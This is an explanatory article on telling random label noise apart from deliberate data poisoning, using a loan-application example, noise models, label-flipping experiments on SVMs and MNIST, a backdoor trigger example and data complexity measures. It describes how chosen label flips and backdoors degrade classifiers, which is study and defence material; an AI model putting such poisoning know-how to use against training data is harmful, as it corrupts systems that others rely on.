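# Telling Random Label Noise from Data Poisoning, and Estimating How Many Labels Are Wrong

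## What is the difference between random label noise and a poisoning attack?

A classifier learns to sort inputs into categories from training examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an image or a row of figures, with a category label assigned by a person or program. Almost any large training set contains some wrong labels, and most of them have ordinary causes. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, list poor or insufficient information, mistakes by experts, tasks on which experts disagree, and encoding errors, which by the estimates they cite affect around five percent of entries in real-world databases. Cheap substitutes for expert annotation add more wrong labels. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, name crowd workers, web scraping and hand-written labelling rules as examples.

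Label noise is ordinary error in the labels. A few wrong labels are instead planted by someone who stands to gain from them, which is a form of poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. A bank that finds poisoning in its records has to look for an intruder as well as clean the data, and it cannot assume that the damage is spread evenly.

Take such a bank, which trains a classifier on 1,000 past loan applications. In truth 800 of the applicants were good risks and 200 were bad risks, but the bank's file has the wrong label for 50 of them. The noise rate, written η, is the share of examples whose recorded label differs from the true one, so here η is 5%. The 50 errors could have come about in several ways:

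- A faulty import script flips each label with probability 5%, whoever the applicant is. On average 40 good risks become bad and 10 bad risks become good.
- The entry form defaults to "good" when a clerk skips a field. It turns 40 of the 200 bad risks into good ones, while stray typing errors turn 10 of the 800 good risks into bad ones.
- Annotators handle the clear files correctly and stumble on 125 borderline ones (100 good risks and 25 bad), each of which they mislabel with probability 0.4.
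- A self-employed man with an irregular income, who means to apply next year, gets at the file and relabels as good the 50 bad risks that most resemble him.

The script, the form and the annotators produce label noise in the strict sense, because no one selects examples in order to do harm. The applicant chooses which labels to flip, and his budget is the number he is able to change. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a would-be borrower tampers with a bank's training set to get his loan approved. The paper expresses the budget as a share of the training set and calls it η, the same symbol used for the noise rate. However, the budget is the most an adversary may change, while the noise rate measures how many labels are actually wrong.

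### Noise that depends on nothing, on the class, or on the example

The script's errors are symmetric noise, meaning that every label is equally likely to flip and a flipped label is equally likely to become any other class. With C classes and a flip probability of η, a label stays the same with probability 1 − η and changes to each wrong class with probability η/(C − 1) (*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, 2026). With ten classes and η = 5%, that is about 0.56% for each wrong class.

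The entry form produces class-conditional noise, in which the chance of a flip depends on the true class but not on the individual application. A transition matrix T describes it completely. Its entry T(i,j) is the probability that an example of true class i carries the recorded label j, so each row adds up to one:

| True class | Recorded as good | Recorded as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good risk (80% of applicants) | 0.9875 | 0.0125 |
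| Bad risk (20% of applicants) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The overall noise rate is the average of the classes' error probabilities, weighted by class size, or η = Σᵢ P(true class i) × (1 − T(i,i)). For the form this gives 0.8 × 0.0125 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.05. The script has 0.05 off the diagonal in both rows, so its rate is also 5%. The two distort the file differently, since the form leaves 830 recorded good risks and the script about 770. The order of the indices is worth checking before copying a formula from the literature, because Chibane and colleagues and *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) both put the recorded class first.

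Under class-conditional noise with two classes, the usual requirement for learning is that the two flip rates sum to less than one, so more than half the labels in one class can be wrong (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*). If the rates summed to exactly one, a good risk and a bad risk would be equally likely to be recorded as "good", and the labels would carry no information.

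The annotators' errors are instance-dependent noise, meaning that the flip probability depends on the example itself. Each application has its own row of probabilities, so no single matrix holds for every member of a class, but the rows can be averaged. The annotators mislabel on average 40 of the 800 good risks and 10 of the 200 bad ones, which is 5% of each class, so their averaged matrix is identical to the script's. The applicant's flips leave good risks alone and move a quarter of the bad risks to "good", which gives the same matrix as a careless clerk who mislabelled one bad risk in four at random. A transition matrix shows how many labels moved and between which classes, but not which applications they belonged to.

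Statisticians classify the same cases by what an error depends on, using terms borrowed from the study of missing data. In Frénay and Kabán's version, noise completely at random depends on neither the class nor the input (the script), noise at random depends only on the true class (the form), and noise not at random depends on the input as well (the annotators). The third term is misleading, because the annotators' errors are as random as the script's, though their probability varies from file to file. Diochnos instead uses "at random" for all noise that varies with the class or the input but is otherwise random, and reserves "not at random" for adversaries. Readers who see "noise not at random" therefore have to check whether the writer means errors that depend on the input or errors chosen by an adversary.

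Experimenters mostly inject symmetric noise because it takes only a random draw, but real errors often follow a pattern. In 2014, Frénay and Kabán thought it unclear which type of noise was the most realistic. Chibane and colleagues favour instance-dependent noise, at least for automated labelling. They use 19 text and tabular datasets labelled by rules, such as marking a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant", with noise rates from 3% to 50%. The mistakes such a rule makes all share a feature, so noise can have a pattern without an attacker, and a pattern alone is weak evidence of an attack.

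### Who picks the examples

Early theoretical work often treated poisoning as an extreme case of noise. Diochnos separates them by two criteria. Under noise, a random process determines whether each example can be tampered with as it is generated, and no one chooses which examples are vulnerable. A poisoner chooses which examples to alter and has a budget set in advance.

Several standard noise models fall between the import script and the loan applicant. Random classification noise, the two-class name for symmetric noise, flips each label independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. Massart noise lets the flip probability vary with the input, as long as it never exceeds some bound below one half. The annotators fit this model, with a flip probability of 0.4 on borderline files and zero elsewhere. In malicious classification noise, an adversary gets a chance to change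 each label, independently and with the same probability for every example. Each time he gets that chance, he can flip the label or leave it, and he may base the decision on everything he has seen so far.

That last arrangement would frustrate the applicant. He wants 50 particular files, and with a 5% coin he can open only two or three of them on average. The other files he can open are of little use to him. He gets what he wants only under nasty classification noise, a model in which the adversary sees the whole dataset and picks the examples himself. Diochnos counts this as poisoning, even though it is called noise.

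His chapter includes a result, due to Sloan, which suggests that how labels are selected for corruption matters more than whether the corruption is malicious. Suppose a learner considers a finite list of rules, including the true one, and picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the data. Random flips do not change the ranking of the rules on average. Now suppose a coin toss decides which labels an adversary may flip. If the adversary flips all of them, the result is exactly random noise. Each time he leaves one alone, the true rule gains one agreement, and no other rule can gain more than that. His choices therefore never help a bad rule overtake the true one, and the learner needs no more examples than it would under random noise.

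An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage than the same number of random flips. Diochnos gives an example in which the right answer depends only on how many of an input's n binary features are switched on, so the learner in effect takes a majority vote among the training examples with each count. The attacker picks a set of counts that together cover slightly more than a fraction ε of all inputs, and flips just over half the labels for each count. The majority vote is then wrong for all of those counts, so the learned rule has an error of at least ε, although the attacker flipped only a little over ε/2 of the training labels. With enough features and enough data, flipping slightly more than 5% of the labels can therefore cause an error of 10%. If the same number of flips were made at random, the majority label would still be correct for nearly every count with a reasonable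 number of examples.

The number of corrupted examples distinguishes noise from poisoning less than how those examples are chosen. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a nasty adversary who chooses freely which examples to corrupt, but the number he may corrupt is random, with the same distribution as the number of heads from a biased coin tossed once per example. For 1,000 applications at a 5% rate, he may corrupt 50 on average, give or take about 7, the same as for the import script. Blanc and colleagues also draw the main boundary in a different place from Diochnos. They call noise benign when it treats all examples alike and adversarial when someone may corrupt different examples in different ways. Malicious noise is adversarial under this definition, while Diochnos classes it as noise.

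Their theorems show that the importance of selection depends on whether the input distribution is known. If an efficient learning method has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, tolerance of malicious noise implies tolerance of nasty noise at the same rate, with roughly η more error. If the distribution is known and fixed, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient methods can tolerate may be arbitrarily large, given a standard cryptographic assumption. Both results assume an adversary who may replace the input along with the label, so they do not settle how large the gap is for label flips alone.

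### Two meanings of "targeted"

Writers on poisoning use the word "targeted" in two senses. It can mean that the attacker chooses particular training examples to attack, or that the attacker wants to change certain predictions and leave the rest as they were. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) uses the second sense. In that paper, an indiscriminate attack tries to maximise the classifier's overall loss, a measure of its errors, while a targeted attack changes the prediction for a specific test point and disturbs the overall loss as little as possible.

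Attackers can have other narrow goals. Hanneke and colleagues mention attackers who want one particular wrong label, who want the learner to end up with a particular model, or who go after a subgroup of inputs. A backdoor makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Below, "targeted" describes the attacker's goal, and "chosen" describes label flips on examples that an adversary selected.

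It is easy to run the two together. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, divides label flipping into a random kind that lowers accuracy across all classes and a specific kind that causes errors on one class. That ties the way of selecting to the goal. Yet the survey goes on to describe an attack by Paudice and colleagues that optimises which labels to flip so as to maximise the model's loss, and there the selection is as careful as it could be while the goal is general damage. On the loan data the two questions give four combinations:

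| | Goal: more errors overall (indiscriminate) | Goal: particular predictions (targeted) |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples drawn by lot** | A saboteur flips 50 labels drawn from all 1,000 applications | An applicant relabels as good 50 files drawn from the 200 bad risks |
| **Examples chosen one by one** | A saboteur searches for the 50 flips that raise the overall error most | An applicant relabels as good the 50 bad risks most like himself |

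A saboteur who picks labels at random from the whole file and corrupts them is hard to classify. He was free to choose and had a budget, so he is a poisoner by Diochnos's criteria. But the labels he leaves behind look like symmetric noise, except that the number of corrupted labels is fixed. The criteria concern how the corruption happened, and random noise and a deliberate attack can produce the same file.

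For anyone inspecting data, the main concern is an attack that flips randomly chosen labels within one class to achieve a narrow goal. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network on about 9,600 sound recordings of traffic in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and under 3% trucks. He then chose truck recordings uniformly at random from the training data and relabelled them as cars. Flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the dataset, was enough to make the network classify 95.7% of unseen trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. This is partly because trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most 2.7 points. By contrast, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested label flipping as an indiscriminate attack on two standard image datasets and found that it clearly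 reduced the overall accuracy of linear models.

Dahme's exact figures should be treated with caution because they come from a single-author preprint that tested one architecture with three runs per setting. The training data contained only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips mislabeled roughly a quarter of the class. At the highest poisoning rate, he reports 192 flipped trucks, which is more than the training set contained. Accuracy also did not change at all, which is odd because losing nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by a couple of points, unless the clean model already missed most of them or did worse on other classes. The structure of the attack does not depend on these numbers, though. Within the truck class, the flips are random, and a transition matrix would show them as ordinary class-conditional noise.

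An attacker can target a group of similar inputs instead of a whole class. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines such a group as a set of inputs that lie close together, found by matching features or by clustering. The attacker adds new points instead of altering existing ones, and in the simplest version these are points from the target group with a wrong label. In one experiment on the image dataset CIFAR-10, adding 126 points raised the error on one subpopulation to 74% and left accuracy elsewhere close to that of the clean model.

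An attacker targeting a group like that may not need to choose points within it more carefully. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) first ran an optimised attack until the model got every member of a small subpopulation wrong, then gave a random label-flipping attack the same number of poisoning points. The random attack came fairly close to the same result. Members of a small group resemble one another, so a wrong label on any of them affects how the model classifies the rest. Random flipping became less effective as the group grew, and it did much worse when the target was the entire population.

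## How well does random label flipping simulate poisoning?

Hardly any training sets come with a record of which labels an attacker changed, so researchers who study poisoning usually create the bad labels themselves. The simplest method is to flip some labels at random in a dataset with trustworthy labels and measure how much worse the trained model performs. Some papers call this a label-flipping attack, although it produces the same kind of random errors as the bank's faulty import script.

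### The recipe and its true noise rate

The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a rate r and draw that share of the training examples uniformly at random, without drawing any example twice.
2. Give each drawn example a new label and leave its input alone.
3. Train a model on the altered data, and train a second one on the original data for comparison.
4. Test both on separate examples with correct labels.

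The rate tends to go wrong in step 2. If the program picks the new label from all k classes, it will pick the old label one time in k, so the true noise rate is r(k − 1)/k. With ten classes, a nominal 20% is really 18%. With two classes it is only 10%, so the true noise rates of two experiments that both report "20% noise" on the loan data may differ by a factor of two. The program should pick only from the k − 1 wrong labels, and counting how many labels actually changed is a useful check.

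The recipe also assumes that the original labels are correct. If 5% of the labels in a two-class dataset are already wrong, flipping 20% at random corrects some of those errors, so the final noise rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%, rather than 25%.

Pairwise flips, unlike symmetric ones, give every mislabelled example of a class the same wrong label. Handwritten sevens, for example, are mislabelled only as ones, as happens when annotators confuse two similar categories. This makes learning much harder at the same noise rate. At a rate of 45% with ten classes, symmetric flips leave 55% of the sevens correctly labelled and 5% under each of the nine other digits, so the right label is still by far the most common. Pairwise flips also leave 55% correctly labelled, but label the other 45% as ones. The true label stops being the most common at a noise rate of 50% under pairwise flips, but only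 at 90% under symmetric flips.

A third variant puts the errors where the classes are hard to tell apart. The experimenter trains a classifier on the clean data, measures how far each example lies from the decision boundary (the line or surface where the predicted class changes), and flips mainly the labels of examples close to it. In *New label noise injection methods for the evaluation of noise filters*, Garcia, Lehmann and colleagues (2019) considered this borderline noise as a way to test programs that remove suspect examples before training. Borderline flips resemble the bank annotators' mistakes more than symmetric flips do.

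### Why symmetric flips are a weak attack

Take a classifier for two classes with a true error of e, which is the share of new examples it gets wrong. Now compare its predictions with labels that have flipped at rate η. It disagrees with a recorded label in two cases. Either the label is intact and the classifier is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)e, or the label has flipped and the classifier is right, which has probability η(1 − e). Together these give

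noisy error = η + (1 − 2η)e

Diochnos traces this result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed random classification noise in 1988. Suppose η is 0.2 and the bank has to choose between classifier A, with a true error of 0.05, and classifier B, with a true error of 0.15. A gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. About 10 of those applications have labels that flipped to match A's mistake, so A disagrees with the other 40 labels. A also disagrees with the labels of about 190 of the 950 applications it gets right, because those labels have flipped. The total is about 230 disagreements, a noisy error of 0.23. For B, the formula gives a noisy error of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.29.

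Both classifiers look much worse than they are, but A still looks better than B. As long as η is below one half, the more accurate of any two classifiers will still look better, even if neither is perfect. So with enough data, a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the labels will choose the same one it would have chosen with clean labels. This applies to any data with two possible labels, including the preference data used to train language models, where annotators mark the better of two responses and a flip marks the other one instead.

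The result extends to k classes. When the classifier is wrong, a flipped label has a 1/(k − 1) chance of matching its prediction, so the noisy error is η + (1 − ηk/(k − 1))e. With ten classes and η = 0.2, A and B have noisy errors of about 0.24 and 0.32. A has the lower noisy error at any noise rate below 90%, the rate at which the true label stops being the most common one.

Random flips do make the better classifier harder to recognise. In the two-class example they shrink the gap between A and B from 0.10 to 0.06, and in general they multiply it by 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data, which is about 2.8 times as much at η = 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. Symmetric noise of 20% therefore does roughly as much harm as discarding 64% of the dataset.

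Diochnos gives a sample size that is sufficient for a learner choosing from a finite list of classifiers that includes the true one:

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here |H| is the number of classifiers on the list, ε is the error the learner must stay below, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For 1,000 classifiers, an error below 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,100 examples without noise, 5,900 at a noise rate of 20%, and 53,000 at 40%. These numbers are higher than necessary, since Laird later proved a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

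An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm with fewer flips. Suppose that among 1,000 applications, A and B both get the same 50 wrong, and B gets another 100 wrong. Only the labels of those 100 can affect which classifier scores better. Random flips at a rate of 20% change about 200 labels, but only about 20 of those 100. B would need more than 50 of them changed to come out ahead, which practically never happens. If an attacker flips just 51 labels, all among those 100, A disagrees with 101 labels and B with 99, so the bank picks B.

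### Where the argument breaks down

The ranking can fail even under random noise if the flip rate differs between classes. The bank's entry form mislabels 1.25% of good risks and 20% of bad risks. A classifier's mistake on a good risk therefore adds 0.975 to its expected number of disagreements with the form's labels, while a mistake on a bad risk adds only 0.6. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applications, one classifier misjudges 50 good risks and another misjudges 60 bad risks. The first is better on clean labels, with an error of 5% against 6%. On the form's labels, its expected error is about 9.9%, against 8.6% for the second. A learner using those labels would pick the worse classifier even with unlimited data and an overall noise rate of just 5%.

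A learner that memorises its training data can also do badly, even when the noise is symmetric. The formula applies to a classifier that does not depend on which labels flipped. A learner that copies the label of the most similar training example matches every training label, including the false ones, so it scores better on the training data than the true rule does. If similar inputs always share a true class, its error on clean test data equals the noise rate, because each label it copies is wrong with probability η. At η = 0.2 its error is 20%, whereas it would have been zero with clean training labels. On fresh data with noisy labels the formula applies again and gives the memoriser an error of 32%, compared with 20% for the true rule. A separate validation set can therefore reveal memorisation even if its labels are noisy too.

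The third problem is that most learners minimise a smoother penalty than the number of disagreements, because finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements is often too slow. The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can, uses a penalty called hinge loss, which is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and grows with distance on the wrong side. One flipped label far from the boundary can therefore add more to the total penalty than several close to it, and the SVM moves its boundary to reduce that total. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a result by Manwani and Sastry that hinge loss is not robust to uniform label noise, meaning that the noise can change the error of the resulting classifier. More data does not necessarily fix this, because the problem comes from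 the penalty the SVM minimises.

### Random flips on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The indiscriminate attack in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* is a test of symmetric noise. The experimenters drew training images uniformly at random and gave each a random incorrect label, so their stated rates of 5%, 10% and 20% are also the true noise rates. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, each with ten classes. From each collection they took 8,000 training images and 2,000 clean test images. They compared logistic regression and a linear SVM, which both draw straight boundaries, with a random forest, which takes the combined prediction of 100 decision trees. The test accuracies were:

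| Dataset and model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.4% |

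Even with 20% of the labels wrong, no model lost more than about seven points of accuracy. The random forest lost less than one point at every flip rate. Its losses could be chance, because the experiment used a single random seed and the standard error of accuracy on 2,000 test images is about half a point to one point. The linear SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, which is probably also chance.

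With unlimited data, a learner that minimised its number of disagreements with the labels would have lost no accuracy. The linear models may have lost accuracy because they memorised false labels. Logistic regression had 7,850 adjustable numbers (785 for each of the ten classes) and only 8,000 images to learn from, so it had a lot of room to fit individual false labels. Hinge loss is an additional problem for the linear SVM. A single tree in a random forest can also memorise labels, but each tree is normally trained on a different random sample of the data, so the other trees tend to outvote a mistake caused by one flipped label. The experiment was not designed to separate these causes.

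### Flips chosen to do damage

The difference between random and chosen flips has been clear since the early 2010s, at least for SVMs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an adversary who controls part of the training data can subvert an SVM's learning. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, compared four ways of choosing which labels to flip under the same budget. They flipped random labels, those closest to the decision boundary (which they compare to a thoughtless labeller), those furthest from it (which they compare to a malicious labeller who gets the obvious cases wrong), or a set found by optimisation. The optimisation looks for false labels that the original classifier fits badly but a retrained one would fit well, so that the retrained classifier gets the true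 labels wrong.

The first test used 100 artificial training points and flipped 20 of their labels. For an SVM with an RBF kernel, which allows the boundary to curve, optimised flips raised the test error from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error.

They then ran all four strategies on ten real datasets and recorded what share of the labels had to flip before the SVM's error reached 50%, which is no better than guessing on their balanced test sets. The averages over the ten datasets, with 200 training examples each, are:

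| Which labels flip | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the boundary | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| Optimised | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Random flips reduced the linear SVM to guessing only when about 42% of labels were flipped, close to the 50% at which two-class labels carry no information. The optimised attack needed about two thirds as many flips as random flipping against the linear SVM, and two fifths as many against the curved one. Against the linear SVM, flipping the labels furthest from the boundary worked as well as the optimisation, so most of the gain came from choosing the obvious cases. Flips near the boundary did less damage than random ones. Borderline noise may therefore imitate this kind of attack even less well than random flips do, though it may be a realistic test of annotator error.

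Results varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. On covtype, the curved SVM reached 50% error after 6.6% random flips or 2.2% optimised flips, but it was apparently wrong more than a third of the time before any labels were flipped. The curved SVM also became harder to poison as the training set grew. On a9a, the proportion of labels that optimised flipping had to change rose from 7.7% with 100 examples to 14.1% with 300, so these percentages should not be applied to datasets with millions of examples.

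In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) found similar results with a larger set of attacks. They tested seven strategies for flipping 20 of 200 training labels, and the most damaging one raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. Their random baseline was a little stronger than ordinary noise because they kept the most damaging of ten random draws. They had expected the RBF kernel to give some protection, since earlier theory recommended kernels of this type against changes to the training data. The kernel gave none here, and they suggest that a curved boundary may be easier to bend with well-placed flips.

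These experiments favor the attacker, who knows the learning method and the whole training set and can change any label equally easily. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues left the study of attackers with less knowledge to later work. But none of the attacks is the worst possible. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert gave up an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core computer. The true gap between random flips and the worst flips is therefore at least as large as the one they measured.

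### Random flips within one small class

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an attack on a small class. After 48 truck labels were flipped in Dahme's traffic recordings, overall accuracy was 87.6%, while a network that always predicted "car" would score about 84%. Dahme also gives a general bound. If a class makes up a share β of the test data (2.7% for the trucks) and the predictions for all other classes stay the same, losing the class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most β.

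The bound is correct under those conditions, but it doesn't show that such attacks are "provably invisible" to accuracy monitoring, as Dahme claims. An accuracy of 87.6% measured on 2,000 test recordings has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so someone with a reliable accuracy figure from clean data could notice a drop of 2.7 points. Victims usually have no such figure, which is a better reason to distrust overall accuracy. If the test labels are clean, checking the accuracy of each class separately would reveal the problem, as Dahme acknowledges in his list of defences.

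The usual method of flipping labels at random would not have reproduced this attack. If a program had drawn 48 recordings at random from the whole dataset, only one or two would have been trucks. Mislabelling a quarter of the trucks with symmetric noise would require a noise rate of about 25% across all classes, and most of the changed labels would be on recordings of cars.

The size of the effect is still surprising, because about three quarters of the truck recordings kept their correct label. In a group of similar recordings that was almost all trucks, "truck" would still be the majority label. Relabeling a quarter of the trucks as "car" can change the majority only in groups where trucks originally made up between about 50% and 68% of the recordings. For the network to classify nearly every truck as a car, trucks must have sounded very much like cars, or the network must have needed more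 than the remaining 130 or so examples to learn the class. Quadrupling the number of flips did not increase the attack's success, which stayed between 94.9% and 95.7%. This would make sense if the network had barely learned the truck class even without the flips, but Dahme reports that the clean model classified almost no trucks as cars. Someone should repeat the experiment with more trucks and publish the results for every class.

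### Careless labelling and worst-case security

Random flipping is a sound test of whether a model can tolerate careless labelling, as long as the flips resemble the real mistakes. A bank testing the effect of its clerks' mistakes should flip the labels of good and bad risks at the separate error rates that its entry form produces. Flipping 5% of all labels would give the same overall noise rate but would not reproduce the reversed ranking that the form can cause. The bank should also repeat the random flipping several times and report the accuracy for each class.

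Withstanding random label flips is weak evidence that a model is secure against poisoning. Of the models tested in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, the random forest coped best with random flips, and flipping 20% of the MNIST labels barely affected it. The paper also tested a backdoor attack that stamped a small white square on 5% of the training digits and labelled them all "zero". The random forest then classified every non-zero digit with the square as a zero, while its accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 94.8%. This backdoor is a different attack from label flipping because it changed the images as well as the labels.

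A defence that assumes random label errors can work against random flips but fail against chosen ones. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed a correction to the SVM. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that this correction assumes every label flips independently with the same probability. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted their attack to the corrected SVM, the SVM resisted random flips, but optimised flips still degraded it badly.

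Averages also don't show the cases an attacker would look for. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 attacks on 100 aircraft images from CIFAR-10, each meant to make a model assign one image to a particular wrong class. The attacks altered training images slightly and left their labels alone. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials. An attacker who can choose his target would choose an easy one. The average damage from random label flips has the same weakness, because it describes a typical set of flips and an attacker can choose a much more harmful set.

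Security testers therefore have to search for damaging flips. They can start by flipping the labels of the points furthest from the decision boundary, which takes little compute and worked well against linear SVMs. If a small number of these flips ruins the model, the tester has found a real vulnerability. If not, a better search might still find flips that do.

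## Which data complexity measures rise with label noise?

The researchers in these experiments knew how many labels they had flipped, but a bank that inherits a file of loan applications has to look in the data for signs of how many labels are wrong. One possible sign is a complexity measure, which quantifies how hard the classes in a labelled dataset are to separate. A wrong label usually leaves an example surrounded by examples of another class. This makes the classes look more mixed than they are, so many complexity measures rise with label noise. These measures also rise when the classes really are mixed, so it is hard to estimate the noise rate from them.

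### Six families of measures

Most later work builds on a set of measures that Ho and Basu published in 2002. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* (Ho, 2003) sorts them into three groups: how much the values of single features overlap between classes, how well a boundary separates the classes, and what shape and density the classes have. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) extends the set to 22 measures in six families and rescales them so that a higher value always means a harder problem. In Ho's versions of F1 and F3, a higher value means an easier problem, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

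The six families, with the measures used below, are:

- Feature overlap. F1 looks for the single feature that separates the classes best. For each feature, a ratio r divides the scatter between the class averages by the scatter of examples around their own class average, and F1 = 1/(1 + the largest r). F2 measures how much of the range of each feature the classes share, and multiplies these shares together.
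- Linearity. L2 is the share of training examples that a linear SVM gets wrong.
- Neighbourhood. N1, N2 and N3 compare each example's label with the labels of examples close to it.
- Network. These measures link all pairs of examples that lie within a set distance of each other, cut the links between different classes, and describe the network that remains. Density, for example, is one minus the number of remaining links divided by the number of possible pairs.
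- Dimensionality. T2 is the number of features divided by the number of examples, and T3 and T4 are refinements of it.
- Class balance. C1 is zero when all classes are equally large and approaches one as a single class takes over.

The last two families don't help find label noise. The dimensionality measures don't use the labels, so flipping labels doesn't change them. The class balance measures depend only on how many examples have each label, and noise can raise or lower them. The bank's file has a C1 of 0.28 with correct labels. The faulty import script lowers it to 0.22 because symmetric noise makes the classes more equal in size, while the entry form raises it to 0.34 at the same noise rate.

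The neighbourhood measure N1 uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the examples with the smallest total length. The tree depends only on the inputs. *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (2020) defines N1 as the share of examples with at least one link to an example with a different label. The software library *problexity* (2022) instead divides the number of links between classes by the number of examples, which gives a lower value on the same data.

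N2 is s/(1 + s), where s is the sum of every example's distance to its nearest neighbour of the same class, divided by the sum of every example's distance to its nearest neighbour of another class. N3 is the share of examples whose nearest neighbour has a different label, which is also the error rate of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest other example.

### One wrong label among ten applicants

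Suppose the bank knows only what percentage of income each of ten applicants spends on debt payments. The good risks spend 10, 12, 15, 19 and 21%, and the bad risks spend 40, 43, 45, 49 and 52%. With a single feature, the minimum spanning tree is a chain that links each applicant to the one with the next higher percentage.

With correct labels, the chain crosses between the classes once, from 21 to 40. That link joins two of the ten applicants, so N1 is 0.2. Every applicant is in the same class as their nearest neighbour, so N3 is zero.

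Relabelling the applicant at 12% as a bad risk makes the links from 10 to 12 and from 12 to 15 run between classes too. Five applicants (those at 10, 12, 15, 21 and 40%) now have a link to the other class, so N1 rises to 0.5. The applicant at 12% has a different label from its nearest neighbour, at 10%. It is also the nearest neighbour of the applicants at 10% and 15%, so their labels differ from their nearest neighbour's too, and N3 rises to 0.3. The table also gives the other measures and the results of flipping the applicant at 21% instead. L2 here is the smallest error that any single cut-off can achieve. The network links applicants whose percentages differ by less than 15% of the full range, the distance that Lorena and colleagues' software uses.

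| Measure | Correct labels | 12% relabelled as bad | 21% relabelled as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| L2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| N1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| N2 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| N3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Density | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The same number of wrong labels can therefore have very different effects. The applicant at 21% is next to the boundary, and relabelling it moves the boundary without creating a new one. N1 and L2 do not change. Density barely changes in either case, because most pairs of applicants were already too far apart to be linked.

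F2 has the opposite problem, because it depends only on the highest and lowest value in each class. It is zero when the labels are correct, but jumps to 0.88 if the applicants at 10% and 52% swap labels. Lorena and colleagues point out that a single noisy example can disrupt F2. In a large dataset, a few flips far from the boundary would bring it close to its maximum, so it could not distinguish 1% noise from 20%.

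N3 after one flip depends on which applicant is flipped, but it averages 0.2 over the ten possible flips. The flipped applicant now disagrees with its nearest neighbour, and every applicant whose nearest neighbour is the flipped one now disagrees with it. Each of the ten has exactly one nearest neighbour, so an applicant is the nearest neighbour of one other on average, and a flip causes an average of two disagreements among the ten.

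### The response of N3 to symmetric noise

The same reasoning gives a formula for larger datasets. Take an example and its nearest neighbour in a problem with two classes, and let d be the probability that their true labels differ. Each recorded label flips independently with probability η. The recorded labels differ in two cases:

- The true labels agree and exactly one of them flips. This has probability (1 − d) × 2η(1 − η).
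- The true labels differ and either both flip or neither does. This has probability d × (1 − 2η(1 − η)).

Adding the two gives the expected value:

N3 = 2η(1 − η) + (1 − 2η)²d

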